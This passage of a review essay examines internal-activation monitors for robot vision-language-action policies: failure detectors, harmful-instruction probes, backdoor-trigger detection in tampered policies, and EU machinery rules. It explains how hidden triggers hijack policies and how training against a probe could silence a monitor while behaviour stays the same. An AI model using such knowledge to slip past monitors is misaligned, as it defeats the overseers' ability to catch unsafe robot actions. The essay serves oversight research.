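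Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that a driving model can give an explanation fully consistent with its path while computing the path some other way. Checking that the two match therefore doesn't show that the reasoning produced the path. They compared two versions of such a model on 200 scenes and found that further training often improved the predicted path even where the reasoning was no better. A robot may also write a sound plan and then move in a way that doesn't carry it out, a problem that *Do What You Say* (2025) tries to fix.

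An overseer could hold back the action until the explanation is complete and has been checked, but that would lose the main practical benefit of acting first, which is speed. In Lin and colleagues' driving task, the command takes about 3 tokens and the reasoning about 130, so a car that doesn't wait for the explanation gets its command roughly 44 times sooner. Any check before that car moves has to use the inputs, the activations or the command itself.

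## How early and how reliably can internal signals warn of failure?

Most researchers who have built alarms from a robot's activations predict whether the robot will fail, rather than what it is about to do. Failure is easier to label than intention, because anyone watching a recording can see whether, for example, a mug ended up on the shelf. These detectors generally do better than guessing, even on tasks they weren't trained on. It is less clear how early they warn of failure and how often they raise false alarms.

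### From hidden states to an alarm

Many later detectors build on the design in *SAFE* (2025) or use it as a baseline. Each time the policy produces an action, SAFE's detector takes the hidden vectors from the policy's last layer, just before the policy converts them into action tokens or a velocity. It merges them into a single vector $e_t$, and a small network turns the $e_t$ vectors into a failure score without changing the policy.

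To train the network, the SAFE researchers ran each policy on several tasks and labelled every rollout as a success or a failure. They didn't mark when a failed rollout went wrong, so every moment of it counts as failure, including a perfectly good approach and grasp at the start. They tried two kinds of network. One is recurrent, so its score depends on the whole run so far. The other scores each moment separately and adds up the results:

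$$s_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

Here $g$ is the small network and $\sigma$ squeezes its output to between 0 and 1.

The alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold that varies over the run. The researchers calibrate this threshold with functional conformal prediction, using only successful runs. They compute the average score $\mu_t$ at each moment, then choose a margin $h_t$ wide enough that a share $1-\alpha$ of successful runs never rises above $\mu_t + h_t$. With $\alpha = 0.15$, about 85 of 100 successful runs should finish without an alarm. This guarantee depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs, and it doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses.

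For testing, they held out some tasks entirely, such as 3 of the 10 long LIBERO tasks. Across four simulated combinations of policy and benchmark, the version that adds up scores averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on the held-out tasks. The best alternative, which only measures whether the policy's current vector is closer to vectors from failed runs or successful ones, reached 0.74.

These figures use the highest score from the whole rollout, so an alarm raised after the failure counts as much as one raised before it. In the failed runs that SAFE illustrates from a physical arm, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper.

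### Does the alarm come before the mistake?

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) suspected that SAFE's labels cause some of the delay. A network trained on the aftermath of failures learns what a run looks like after it has failed, which may differ from what it looks like when it is about to fail. For their detector, VLA-TuG, they had Google's Gemini model watch recorded failures and mark the moment when the mistake that caused the failure became apparent, or when a person would have taken over. They excluded everything after that moment from the training data. The detector reads a layer of the vision-language model in π0.5 or GR00T N1.7.

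They counted a failure as caught only if the alarm came at or before the marked moment. The comparison included two detectors that monitor the policy's actions. STAC checks whether successive action chunks agree where they overlap. The detector in *ActProbe* (2026) uses the consistency of the actions and the size of the movements. The table gives the percentage of failures caught in time on unseen tasks, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%:

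| Unseen tasks | VLA-TuG | SAFE, recurrent | SAFE, adding up | STAC | ActProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, π0.5 | 47.9 | 34.9 | 39.9 | 36.4 | 26.7 |
| LIBERO, GR00T N1.7 | 47.4 | 51.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 | 30.1 |
| LIBERO-X, new task | 40.2 | 40.4 | 42.3 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| LIBERO-X, new combination of familiar elements | 47.0 | 41.2 | 46.2 | 28.7 | 13.9 |
| LIBERO-X, new skill | 39.0 | 30.1 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 13.6 |
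| Physical robot | 25.8 | 25.1 | 20.2 | – | – |

A detector that picked runs at random and sounded the alarm at the start of each would score 20. On the physical robot, the best detector scores less than six points higher. Scores can fall below 20 because late alarms count as misses.

Podolinsky and colleagues report that VLA-TuG leads the recurrent version of SAFE by up to 30%, a figure that comes from the tests on new skills. On new combinations, the other version of SAFE comes within a point of VLA-TuG. Training on the run-up to a failure seems to help, since the other labelling schemes they tried lowered early detection on LIBERO-X. Even in simulation, though, VLA-TuG catches fewer than half the failures in time on this measure.

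VLA-TuG also predicts the kind of failure from a list of ten, such as a failed grasp or a lack of progress. On unseen simulated tasks, its balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the ten kinds) was up to 79% higher than that of a baseline that always names the most common kind. The baseline scores 10% if all ten kinds occur, so the detector would have reached about 18% at best. On an unseen task with the physical robot, the improvement was only 8%.

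Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, tackled the same labelling problem without marking any failure times for training. Their detector, Hide-and-Seek, learns from pairs of failed and successful runs, mainly by minimising

$$\max\!\Big(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\Big)$$

This term is zero once the highest score in the failed run exceeds the highest score in the successful run by the margin $m$. The peak can come at any time, so the network can give low scores to the part of a failed run that went well. A second term pushes the scores after the sharpest jump in a failed run's score above those before it.

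The next table shows balanced accuracy on held-out tasks, here the average of the share of failures caught at any point and the share of successes that raised no alarm:

| Policy and test | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE, adding up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 83.4% | 77.5% |
| π0, LIBERO | 89.2% | 80.1% |
| π0.5, VLABench | 71.3% | 64.1% |
| π0.5, physical arm, cubes | 91.4% | 79.7% |
| π0.5, physical arm, kitchen objects | 97.2% | 87.8% |

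The results from the physical arm are impressive, but each comes from holding out one task at a time, with 40 rollouts.

To measure the warning time, Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mark the start of each failure. On unseen LIBERO tasks, Hide-and-Seek's alarms came before the marked start by an average of 1.9% of the episode's length for OpenVLA and 5.2% for π0. In a 30-second episode, those leads would be about 0.6 and 1.6 seconds. Alarms from the version of SAFE that adds up scores came after the marked start, by 27% of the episode's length for OpenVLA and 5% for π0.

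These averages cover only the failures that each detector caught. The reference times are also approximate. Four researchers checked a sample and accepted 91% of the ratings, but they saw GPT-5.2's answer first and were told to tolerate small offsets. A half-second error in the marked times would be about as large as the warning time for OpenVLA. These results support the claim that Hide-and-Seek raises an alarm at roughly the time things go wrong.

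### Is it worth looking inside the policy?

Access to a policy's activations is needed only if they give better warnings than its actions alone. In the three simulated settings where the policy outputs action chunks, the version of *SAFE* that adds up scores averaged 0.80 on unseen tasks, compared with 0.74 for a detector that only checks whether successive chunks agree. For π0 on LIBERO, however, SAFE scored 0.73, slightly below the 0.75 of an even simpler method that draws ten actions from the policy and measures how much their gripper commands differ. Drawing ten actions takes π0 about one and a half times as long as drawing one, while SAFE adds less than a millisecond.

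Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tri-Info*, made the most direct comparison, by running one detector with and without internal access. Tri-Info follows three statistics over a sliding window of recent steps:

$$H(A_t), \qquad I(A_t; A_{t+1}), \qquad I(S_t, S_{t+1}; A_t)$$

The entropy $H(A_t)$ measures how varied the robot's actions are. The other two statistics are mutual informations, which measure how much information one quantity gives about another. The second statistic compares successive actions, and the third compares each action with the change in what the robot observes. Entropy drops sharply when the robot freezes and rises sharply when it moves erratically. If the arm keeps moving as if it held an object it never grasped, the third statistic falls because the arm's movements no longer match what happens on the table.

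Yang and colleagues normally compute these statistics from compressed versions of the policy's internal vectors, but they also repeated the analysis using only the executed actions and the robot's joint readings. On π0 and π0.5 in LIBERO, balanced accuracy averaged 88.1% with the internal vectors and 88.0% without them.

The internal vectors helped only when the detector moved to a new setting. Over two transfers, from π0 to π0.5 and from simulation to a physical robot, the detector averaged 86.5% with them and 79.4% without. SAFE, trained on π0, scored 50% on π0.5, which is chance, because their activations are arranged differently. Tri-Info reached 90% on the same transfer with no labelled failures from π0.5, but it needs unlabelled runs of each new policy to learn how to compress that policy's vectors.

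Tri-Info doesn't measure how long before marked failures its warnings come. In one run with a physical robot, Tri-Info's score crossed the threshold shortly before each of two moments when a cup nearly tipped over.

The evidence that activations reveal failure better than images do is weaker. Park and colleagues compared Hide-and-Seek with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model that watched the same OpenVLA runs on LIBERO and judged at every frame whether the robot had failed. Qwen reached 71.2% balanced accuracy, compared with 84.3% for Hide-and-Seek, and took 2.3 seconds per judgement instead of a millisecond. They conclude that activations provide a richer failure signal than images. But Hide-and-Seek had trained on failures from this benchmark, whereas Qwen had only a prompt. A single false alarm was also enough to mark a whole run as a failure, which penalises a monitor that makes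 hundreds of separate judgements. A small image classifier trained on the same rollouts would be a fairer comparison, but the main comparisons in these studies don't include one.

### About 315 false warnings for five failures

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, show that a detector with an excellent score can still be unusable. They ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO tasks, where covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle cut successes from 57 to 17 out of 100 episodes. They trained a linear probe on layer 16 to identify the last steps before a failure.

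Within the failed episodes, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.972. A detector that measured how much the actions changed when the image shifted slightly scored 0.496, no better than guessing. But the probe's training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so part of its score may come from test episodes that were nearly identical to training ones. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering it, without retraining the probe, its AUROC fell to 0.689.

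They also counted how often the probe would interrupt a robot with an unaltered camera image. It raised 3.32 warnings per episode. Suppose a robot carries out 100 jobs, of which 95 go normally and 5 fail. At that rate, the normal jobs alone would produce

$$95 \times 3.32 \approx 315$$

false warnings. If each failure also set off one warning, only one warning in 64 would be right.

The estimate is probably too high. "Clean" in this study means that the image was unaltered, and 43 of the 100 clean episodes failed, so some of the warnings may have been justified. The threshold also made frequent warnings likely. Mahato and Ren set it so that 5% of the steps in clean episodes would exceed it, and their figures imply episodes of roughly 380 steps, which makes about 19 such steps per episode. A stricter threshold would give fewer warnings but miss more failures, and they don't report that trade-off.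 None of the 100 episodes with altered colours failed, compared with 43 with normal colours, which makes the success counts harder to trust.

Thresholds that limit false alarms per episode work much better but don't remove the problem. Park and colleagues used values of $\alpha$ between 0.15 and 0.25, which would allow 14 to 24 false alarms in the 95 normal jobs. If Hide-and-Seek detected 89% of failures and raised no alarm in 89% of successes, close to its result for π0, it would raise about ten false alarms and four or five correct ones.

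The underlying difficulty is that failures are rare in any robot worth deploying. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely an alarm is to be right. If $p$ is the share of runs that fail, then

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR is the share of failures that set off the alarm and FPR is the share of successes that do. For a detector that catches 60% of failures and raises false alarms in 15% of successes, 80% of alarms are right when half the runs fail. When 5% fail, only 17% are right. For half the alarms to be right in that case, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 3%. The 58–71% lower bounds that Podolinsky and colleagues report for their own alarms come from benchmark runs, so an operator would have to recalculate them for a robot that rarely fails.

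Calibration is also less reliable on new tasks. With a threshold set by a standard conformal method, VLA-TuG kept false alarms below the target in 57–71% of runs (each a complete round of training and testing) on familiar tasks, but in at most 21% on unseen ones. An alternative method, Learn-then-Test, searches for a threshold that limits both false alarms and missed failures, and returns none if it can't find one. The false-alarm limit then held on unseen tasks in 40–86% of the runs that received a threshold. This comparison somewhat favours Learn-then-Test, because it leaves out the 4 to 7 of 14 runs that received no threshold, and those were presumably the hardest. Still, it is more useful for an operator to learn before deployment that no threshold was found than to rely on a guarantee that doesn't hold.

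### Can flow-based action experts be probed as well as the backbone?

VLA-TuG reads the vision-language backbone. For π0, SAFE and Hide-and-Seek instead take their vectors from the end of the action expert, just before the policy outputs a velocity. Hide-and-Seek did slightly better on π0 than on OpenVLA, so a flow-based action expert can contain a usable failure signal.

That signal may not survive a change of conditions as well. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested SAFE-style probes in scenes with added clutter or unfamiliar objects and with reworded instructions. They then added altered scenes and instructions to both the training and the calibration data, which raised every score:

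| Policy | How it produces actions | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | Flow matching | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | Tokens | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| π0, physical robot | Flow matching | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| π0-FAST, physical robot | Tokens | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Rajaprakash and colleagues compute this measure, which they call ROC-AUC, from only nine thresholds, and a detector that always predicts failure scores 0. Values below 0.5 therefore don't necessarily mean worse than guessing. The scores are lower for flow matching in both settings, but the policies differ in other ways too. On the physical robot, for example, π0 needed fine-tuning on 20 demonstrations before it could do the tasks at all, and π0-FAST didn't.

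On the other reported measure, F1, SAFE scored 0.41 and SAFECAST 0.54 for π0 on the physical robot. Both did worse than always predicting failure, which scored 0.73 because more than half the runs failed.

In *ProbeAct*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) suggest that the backbone can remain accurate when the action goes wrong. They trained a probe on layer 8 of OpenVLA-OFT to read object positions, and report that its readings stayed accurate in altered scenes where the robot reached for the wrong spot. They attribute the failures to the action head, but the probe can't establish this, since the action head may not have been able to use the information in that form. OpenVLA-OFT also has no flow-based action expert, so the result doesn't settle the question for models that have one.

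Their system detects failure by comparing the probed object positions with the gripper's movement, not by reading failure from the activations. If the gripper rises while the object stays on the table, the grasp has failed. This gives no advance warning, but the reason for each alarm is clear. Pushing the gripper away from places where it had failed raised success on altered LIBERO tasks from 69.6% to 74.1%.

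Researchers could settle the question by recording both parts of π0.5 during the same rollouts and training the same type of detector on each. Podolinsky and colleagues plan to study action-expert layers.

### What sets off the alarm?

A detector can predict failure from elapsed time alone, without reading anything like a decision, because robots that succeed usually finish early and those that fail often continue until time runs out. Suppose the version of SAFE that adds up scores had learned nothing and gave 0.5 at every time step. A run that succeeded after 200 steps would end with a score of 100, and one that timed out after 500 would end with 250. Unless the runs were cut to equal length, the final scores would still distinguish the failed run from the successful one.

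A threshold that varies over time solves only part of this problem. Park and colleagues extend short calibration runs by repeating their last score, so a score that only counted elapsed steps would still cross the threshold once most successful runs had ended. A warning that a job is taking too long can be useful, but a timer could provide it without any internal signals. Yang and colleagues guard against the problem by cutting all runs to the length of the shortest successful one before comparing AUROCs.

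Elapsed time could also explain much of the 0.972 in the occlusion study. Mahato and Ren logged a failure at the time limit when none of their rules for detecting it applied. If that happened often, the steps just before failure were the last steps of the episode. The studies' main comparisons don't include a detector that uses only elapsed time. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) proposes probes of progress as runtime monitors, which would at least make the reliance on progress explicit.

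The detector may instead be recognising unusual scenes, or places where the robot has failed before. On familiar LIBERO tasks with π0.5, the best early detector in Podolinsky and colleagues' comparison was a distance measure that only checks whether the current activations are closer to those from past failures or past successes. It scored 85.7 on those tasks, but 40.2 on unseen tasks and 15.9 on new skills in LIBERO-X. *VLA-Scope* (2026) aims to separate these factors. It classifies how unusual the opening scene and instruction are, then combines the result with separate features from the actions and hidden states in a linear model.

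The policy's own uncertainty is a more interesting candidate. Yang and Mokalla compared several signals from π0.5's action expert on LIBERO and found that low confidence in their probe for movement direction was the strongest sign of failure. Probes for the gripper's state gave weaker signals. Probes trained on meaningless labels didn't give the same signal, so it seems to depend on how clearly the activations indicate a direction. But they summarised each signal over the whole episode, so low confidence could be a result of the failure, as when the arm fumbles after dropping something.

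Other researchers measure uncertainty directly in flow-based policies. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) that these policies have no built-in measure of confidence. Rao and colleagues use the bending of the denoising path to detect failures. Like the variance of the clean-action estimate, these signals can also rise when the policy has two equally good options.

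A little evidence suggests that a detector can respond to the chosen action itself. Park and colleagues had π0 generate several action chunks for the same observation and executed the one with the lowest failure score. Success on held-out LIBERO runs rose from 83.4% to 87.4%. The candidates at each choice shared the same scene and elapsed time, so the score must have reflected differences in the actions or the noise used to generate them. The four-point gain could still be partly luck. These studies didn't edit the activations to test whether the policy uses the signals their detectors read.

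Testing alarms on runs in which the robot smoothly does the wrong task would better distinguish between these explanations. When Jiang and colleagues changed the named object in LIBERO-Object, π0.5 usually finished the original task instead. The scene and object positions were familiar, and the arm probably finished on time. An alarm that depends on strangeness, hesitation or delay should not go off in these runs, even though the robot fails to follow the instruction in all of them. None of these studies appears to have run this test.

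## What would such readings add to human oversight of robots?

An alarm helps only if someone or something can act on it before the harm happens. The time available depends on whether the reading comes from a layer inside one forward pass, a finished action chunk, or a plan that extends beyond the chunk.

### How much time each reading gives

If every denoising step takes equally long, the times that Wu and colleagues measured for π0.5 (61.6 ms with ten steps, 22.0 ms with two) give the cost of one step and the fixed cost of everything else, including the vision-language model:

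$$\frac{61.6 - 22.0}{8} \approx 5 \text{ ms per step}, \qquad 22.0 - 2 \times 5 = 12 \text{ ms fixed}$$

A reading from the middle of the vision-language model would therefore come 50 to 60 ms before the ten-step version finishes its chunk.

A finished chunk gives more time because the robot carries it out gradually. *Being-M0.7* (Yue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid policy that produces chunks of 30 commands and sends them to the robot at 50 per second, so each chunk lasts 0.6 seconds. The policy also predicts image features for the next 4.8 seconds of camera images and uses this prediction for several chunks.

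| Reading | Time before the robot acts | Who could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the action expert, last denoising step | 2–3 ms | Software |
| Middle of the vision-language model, two steps | 10–20 ms | Software |
| Middle of the vision-language model, ten steps | 50–60 ms | Software |
| Finished chunk of 30 commands | None for the first command, 0.58 s for the last | Software |
| Predicted camera images | Up to 4.8 s | A person, if they could read the prediction |

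A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button at an expected signal, and much longer to work out what an unfamiliar warning means. Someone with a finger on the stop button might prevent only the second half of an action chunk, but software can cancel the chunk, slow the arm or lower its force limit within milliseconds.

Only the predicted images give a person time to think, but nobody can look at them directly because Being-M0.7 predicts an image encoder's output rather than pictures. The robot also doesn't have to follow the prediction. When Yue and colleagues trained a version that received only the instruction instead of the prediction, it still succeeded in 105 of 180 simulated trials, compared with 128 for the full model, and did much better than the full model on one task. A decoded prediction would show an overseer the model's forecast of what the robot will see, which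 may differ from what the robot then does.

An overseer can also gain time by making the robot wait. If software holds back a chunk of actions whenever a reading looks suspicious, a person can take as long as they need to review it, and the 50 ms head start hardly matters. This works only if false alarms are rare and stopping is safe. An arm above a table can usually freeze safely, but a humanoid may fall if it stops mid-stride.

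A reading can't reflect something the policy hasn't seen yet. Wu and colleagues measured about 50 ms between a camera capturing an image and the computer receiving it, and 15 ms between a command and the arm's movement. π0.5 itself takes 62 ms, so at least 127 ms pass before a hand that enters the picture can affect the arm. In Being-M0.7, there may also be a delay of up to 0.6 seconds before the next chunk. During that time the activations are based on a scene without the hand, so no probe on them can raise an alarm about it.

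### What the commands don't show

Once the policy has output a chunk of actions, software can calculate where the arm will go and check that path for collisions without reading the activations. Reading the same movement from the activations 50 ms earlier adds very little. The activations are more useful if they contain something that the commands don't, such as which object the robot will eventually grasp.

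Suppose the gripper is 60 cm from a mug and a bowl that stand 10 cm apart, and it moves at 25 cm per second. In one 0.6-second chunk it covers a quarter of the distance, and the straight paths to the two objects are then only 2.5 cm apart. A person watching a display of the planned path couldn't easily tell which object the robot was heading for. A probe that could identify the target from the activations would do so only milliseconds before the first command, but 2.4 seconds before the grasp. The policy might still change its target in a later chunk. Software could also compare the predicted target with the instruction to catch conflicts like those in the changed-noun experiments.

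Readings of rejected options are harder to use. After an accident, an investigator might want to know that a policy had considered a safer route. But in Leela, the late layers correct more moves than they spoil, so an alarm at every abandoned option would mostly interrupt improvements.

Conventional safeguards cover different dangers:

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
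| Fence or laser scanner | A person coming within reach | A harmful task with nobody nearby |
| Force limit | Hard contact, whatever the cause | Light contact with a blade, a spilled liquid |
| Collision check on a chunk | A path through a known obstacle | Anything after the chunk, obstacles missing from the map |
| Display of the planned path | A visibly wrong movement | Which of two nearby objects the robot wants |
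| Probe for the target | The wrong object, before the paths separate | Anything the policy doesn't represent |

The first two also work independently of the policy. If glare hides a person from the policy's camera, the policy's activations probably won't represent that person, but a laser scanner can still detect them. Internal readings are therefore poor substitutes for these safeguards. They could help when the robot's movement is physically safe but it has chosen the wrong object or task.

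### Harmful tasks that go smoothly

A robot that puts poison in a cup without spilling any has completed its task, so a failure detector should stay silent.

In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) tested whether anything else would raise an alarm. They took five ordinary kitchen tasks from LIBERO and added a reason to each instruction, so that one task, for example, became putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. Each harmful reason had three versions, one implying the harm, one stating it as a fact and one announcing it bluntly. They compared three text guards, classifiers that screen requests to chatbots, with a linear probe on π0.5's activations at the words of the instruction.

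| | Harmless reason | Harm implied | Harm stated | Harm announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 completed the task | 97.1% | 95.4% | 96.6% | 95.4% |
| Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 6% | 33% | 92% |
| Flagged by WildGuard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Flagged by Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0% | 2% | 94% |
| Flagged by the probe | 2% | 12% | 16% | 16% |
| Judged harmful by people | 10% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

The probe caught more of the implied requests than any guard but still missed seven out of eight. It also missed most of the blunt requests, which the guards caught easily.

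Robot training seems to be part of the cause. In PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0.5 was built on, the same kind of probe separated harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly. In π0.5, its AUROC was lower by 0.20 for implied harm, 0.17 for stated harm and 0.03 for announced harm. The small drop for announced harm suggests that π0.5's activations still separate most of those requests from harmless ones, and that the alarm threshold, which Karne and Balaji set using few harmless examples, was too strict.

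A classifier that only counted words scored between 0.97 and 1.00. It may have learned the style of the language model that wrote the reasons, so it might do worse on real requests. Even so, an overseer of these robots would have learned more from the instruction's text than from this probe.

Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Dict*, report much better results with a method that both detects and weakens dangerous concepts. They had a language model write instructions about one concept at a time, such as "gasoline" or "knife", and recorded the policy's last-layer activations for each instruction. The main direction of variation among these activations became the concept's entry in a dictionary. While the robot works, the method writes the current activations as a sparse combination of entries with coefficients $z_i$ and computes

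$$s = \sum_{i \in \text{harmful}} w_i\,|z_i|$$

where $w_i$ is the language model's rating of how dangerous the concept is. When $s$ exceeds a threshold, the method shrinks the eight most dangerous coefficients by 60%. On LIBERO tasks with an added hazard, such as a gasoline can on a stove, the share of harmful tasks that succeeded fell from 84.7% to 7.8% for OpenVLA and from 86.3% to 9.1% for π0.5. Success on harmless tasks fell by less than three points.

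The instructions name these hazards explicitly, and the comparison on these tasks includes a safety prompt but no simple word filter. The score also responds to the concept regardless of what the robot does with it. One sentence that Wen and colleagues used to define "gasoline" asks the robot to move the can away from a heater for safety, so a safety precaution could set off the same alarm as an attack. The dictionary covers only hazards that someone thought of in advance. In a test with a vision-language model, 27.6% of attacks succeeded when the dictionary was built for a different benchmark, compared with 10.9% when it was built for the same one.

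A separate model can also judge the scene without reading the policy's activations. In *HazardArena* (2026), a general vision-language model received the camera image, the instruction and a label for the planned interaction. It stopped 87% of unsafe tasks and wrongly stopped 15% of safe ones. Nobody seems to have run such a judge and an activation monitor on the same tasks.

Vision-language models sometimes detect a hazard but still call the scene safe. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) examined 76 pairs of images in which a model had called both the safe and the unsafe scene safe. In 59 of them, the model answered correctly when asked about the hazard itself. An internal reading might recover such hazards, but in these cases asking the model about them directly was enough.

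### Hidden triggers

Someone who tampers with a policy's training can make it behave normally until a particular object, mark or word appears. Against such tampering, an internal monitor has a clearer advantage, because the owner doesn't know which trigger to look for in the image or the instruction.

*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a method related to the logit lens to measure, at every layer, how strongly each image patch supports any output at all. In the tampered models it tested, a visible trigger made this measure unusually uneven across the image in early layers and unusually uniform in late ones. A monitor that checks for this pattern detected the trigger in 3,989 of 4,000 triggered OpenVLA runs and raised no alarm in 4,000 clean ones. It then searched for a small area of the image whose removal returned the measure to normal, and painted over it. On a physical robot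 running a tampered π0.5, this raised success from 1 to 15 of 30 trials on one task and from 1 to 24 on another.

*TMT* (2026) tested detectors on tasks they had not seen during training. Its own detector learns two things from normal runs: what the vectors entering the transformer look like, and how each layer usually changes them. The comparison included TrustVLA and ReDiffuser, an anomaly detector adapted from other work. Each cell gives the share of triggered runs detected, followed by the share of normal runs with a false alarm:

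| What the trigger does | TMT | TrustVLA | ReDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupts the task | 100% / 0.6% | 100% / 0.6% | 100% / 4.0% |
| Sends the robot after another goal | 83.4% / 8.6% | 18.0% / 50.9% | 15.1% / 0.3% |
| Opens the gripper | 73.6% / 0% | 0.4% / 0.4% | 22.8% / 0% |

Disrupted movement is easy to detect, but the anomaly detector misses most cases in which the robot smoothly pursues someone else's goal. This is expected, because the detector looks for abnormal execution.

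On new tasks, nearly all of TMT's detections of the gripper trigger came from the part that follows changes between layers. The researchers chose which layer to follow after a triggered run on a familiar task, so the detector needed an example of one attack before it was ready to detect others. For the gripper trigger, the first alarm came 5.7 policy queries late on average. With a query every 0.6 seconds, as in Being-M0.7, the delay would be 3.4 seconds, far too late to stop a robot from dropping a knife.

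On a physical robot, TMT detected every triggered run on two new tasks without a false alarm. A much simpler anomaly detector that received only the robot's own state, such as its joint positions, did the same, so reading the activations gave no measurable advantage in that test.

### Access, transfer and training pressure

All these monitors need the policy's internal vectors. The owner of a robot with an openly released model can record them, but a customer whose robot uses a model on the manufacturer's server can't. The manufacturer could run the monitor and pass on only its alarms. This would protect the model, but the customer would have to trust safety readings from the company that sells the robot. An outside auditor with access to the model could check the monitor before release.

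Poor transfer to new robots and tasks is a more serious weakness. SAFE did no better than chance when researchers moved it from π0 to π0.5, and TrustVLA did badly in TMT's tests. A manufacturer can retrain a monitor for each new model, and methods that need data only from normal runs make this easier. But a home robot keeps encountering new objects and rooms, and its owner can't supply a calibration set for each.

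Training pressure could make a good monitor unreliable. Suppose developers penalise a policy whenever a linear probe with direction $w$ gives a high reading. A small change $\delta$ in the activations changes the reading by $w \cdot \delta$ and the action by roughly $J\delta$, where $J$ again stands for the action's sensitivities. Training can silence the probe without changing the behaviour if it finds a change with

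$$w \cdot \delta < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad J\delta = 0$$

Training could remove the signal a probe reads without changing the robot's actions, because the policy's internal state has many more dimensions than its output. A chunk of ten commands with seven coordinates each has 70 numbers, whereas π0.5's action expert has 1,024 dimensions at every action position. Removing the signal conflicts with preserving the actions only if the actions depend on the direction the probe reads. This is a practical reason to prefer signals that pass a causal test, since training can't remove those as easily.

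Developers can also keep the monitor out of training and hold a second one in reserve. This doesn't remove the pressure entirely, because if they build several versions of a policy and release the one with the fewest alarms, they may be selecting for policies that don't trigger the monitor rather than policies that behave safely. No published study appears to have tested how a robot policy responds to training against an activation monitor. Fu and colleagues make no claims about attackers who adapt to their monitor.

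### What European rules require

European machinery law relies mostly on safeguards that work whatever the controller computes. The Machinery Regulation becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to a guide from the safety-equipment maker Pilz (2023). The text on EUR-Lex requires most machines to have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. It describes emergency stops as "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute", so a person with a stop button can't be the main protection. Autonomous mobile machines with a remote supervisor must also alert that person to dangerous situations.

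Protective devices must keep people away from moving parts, and the machine must stop or not start if a component is missing or fails. A light curtain can meet this second requirement by triggering a stop when it loses power. A probe doesn't meet it by default, because one that no longer fits the policy after an update may keep giving normal readings.

According to a European Parliament summary, the regulation requires outside assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A learned alarm that stops a robot might fall into this category, although it is debatable whether a probe that stays fixed after training counts as self-evolving.

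The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible, but its requirements will apply to robots indirectly. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under this law, the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will appear only in the Machinery Regulation, and the European Commission has to write them, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation. The French occupational-risk body EUROGIP notes that machinery standards for AI don't exist yet, and that manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime.

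The regulation's rules on stops, guards and protective devices concern what a machine does, and none of them requires a reading from inside a neural network. The Commission's new requirements could change that. It is unclear whether any manufacturer already uses such readings in a product, because a company could do so without announcing it.
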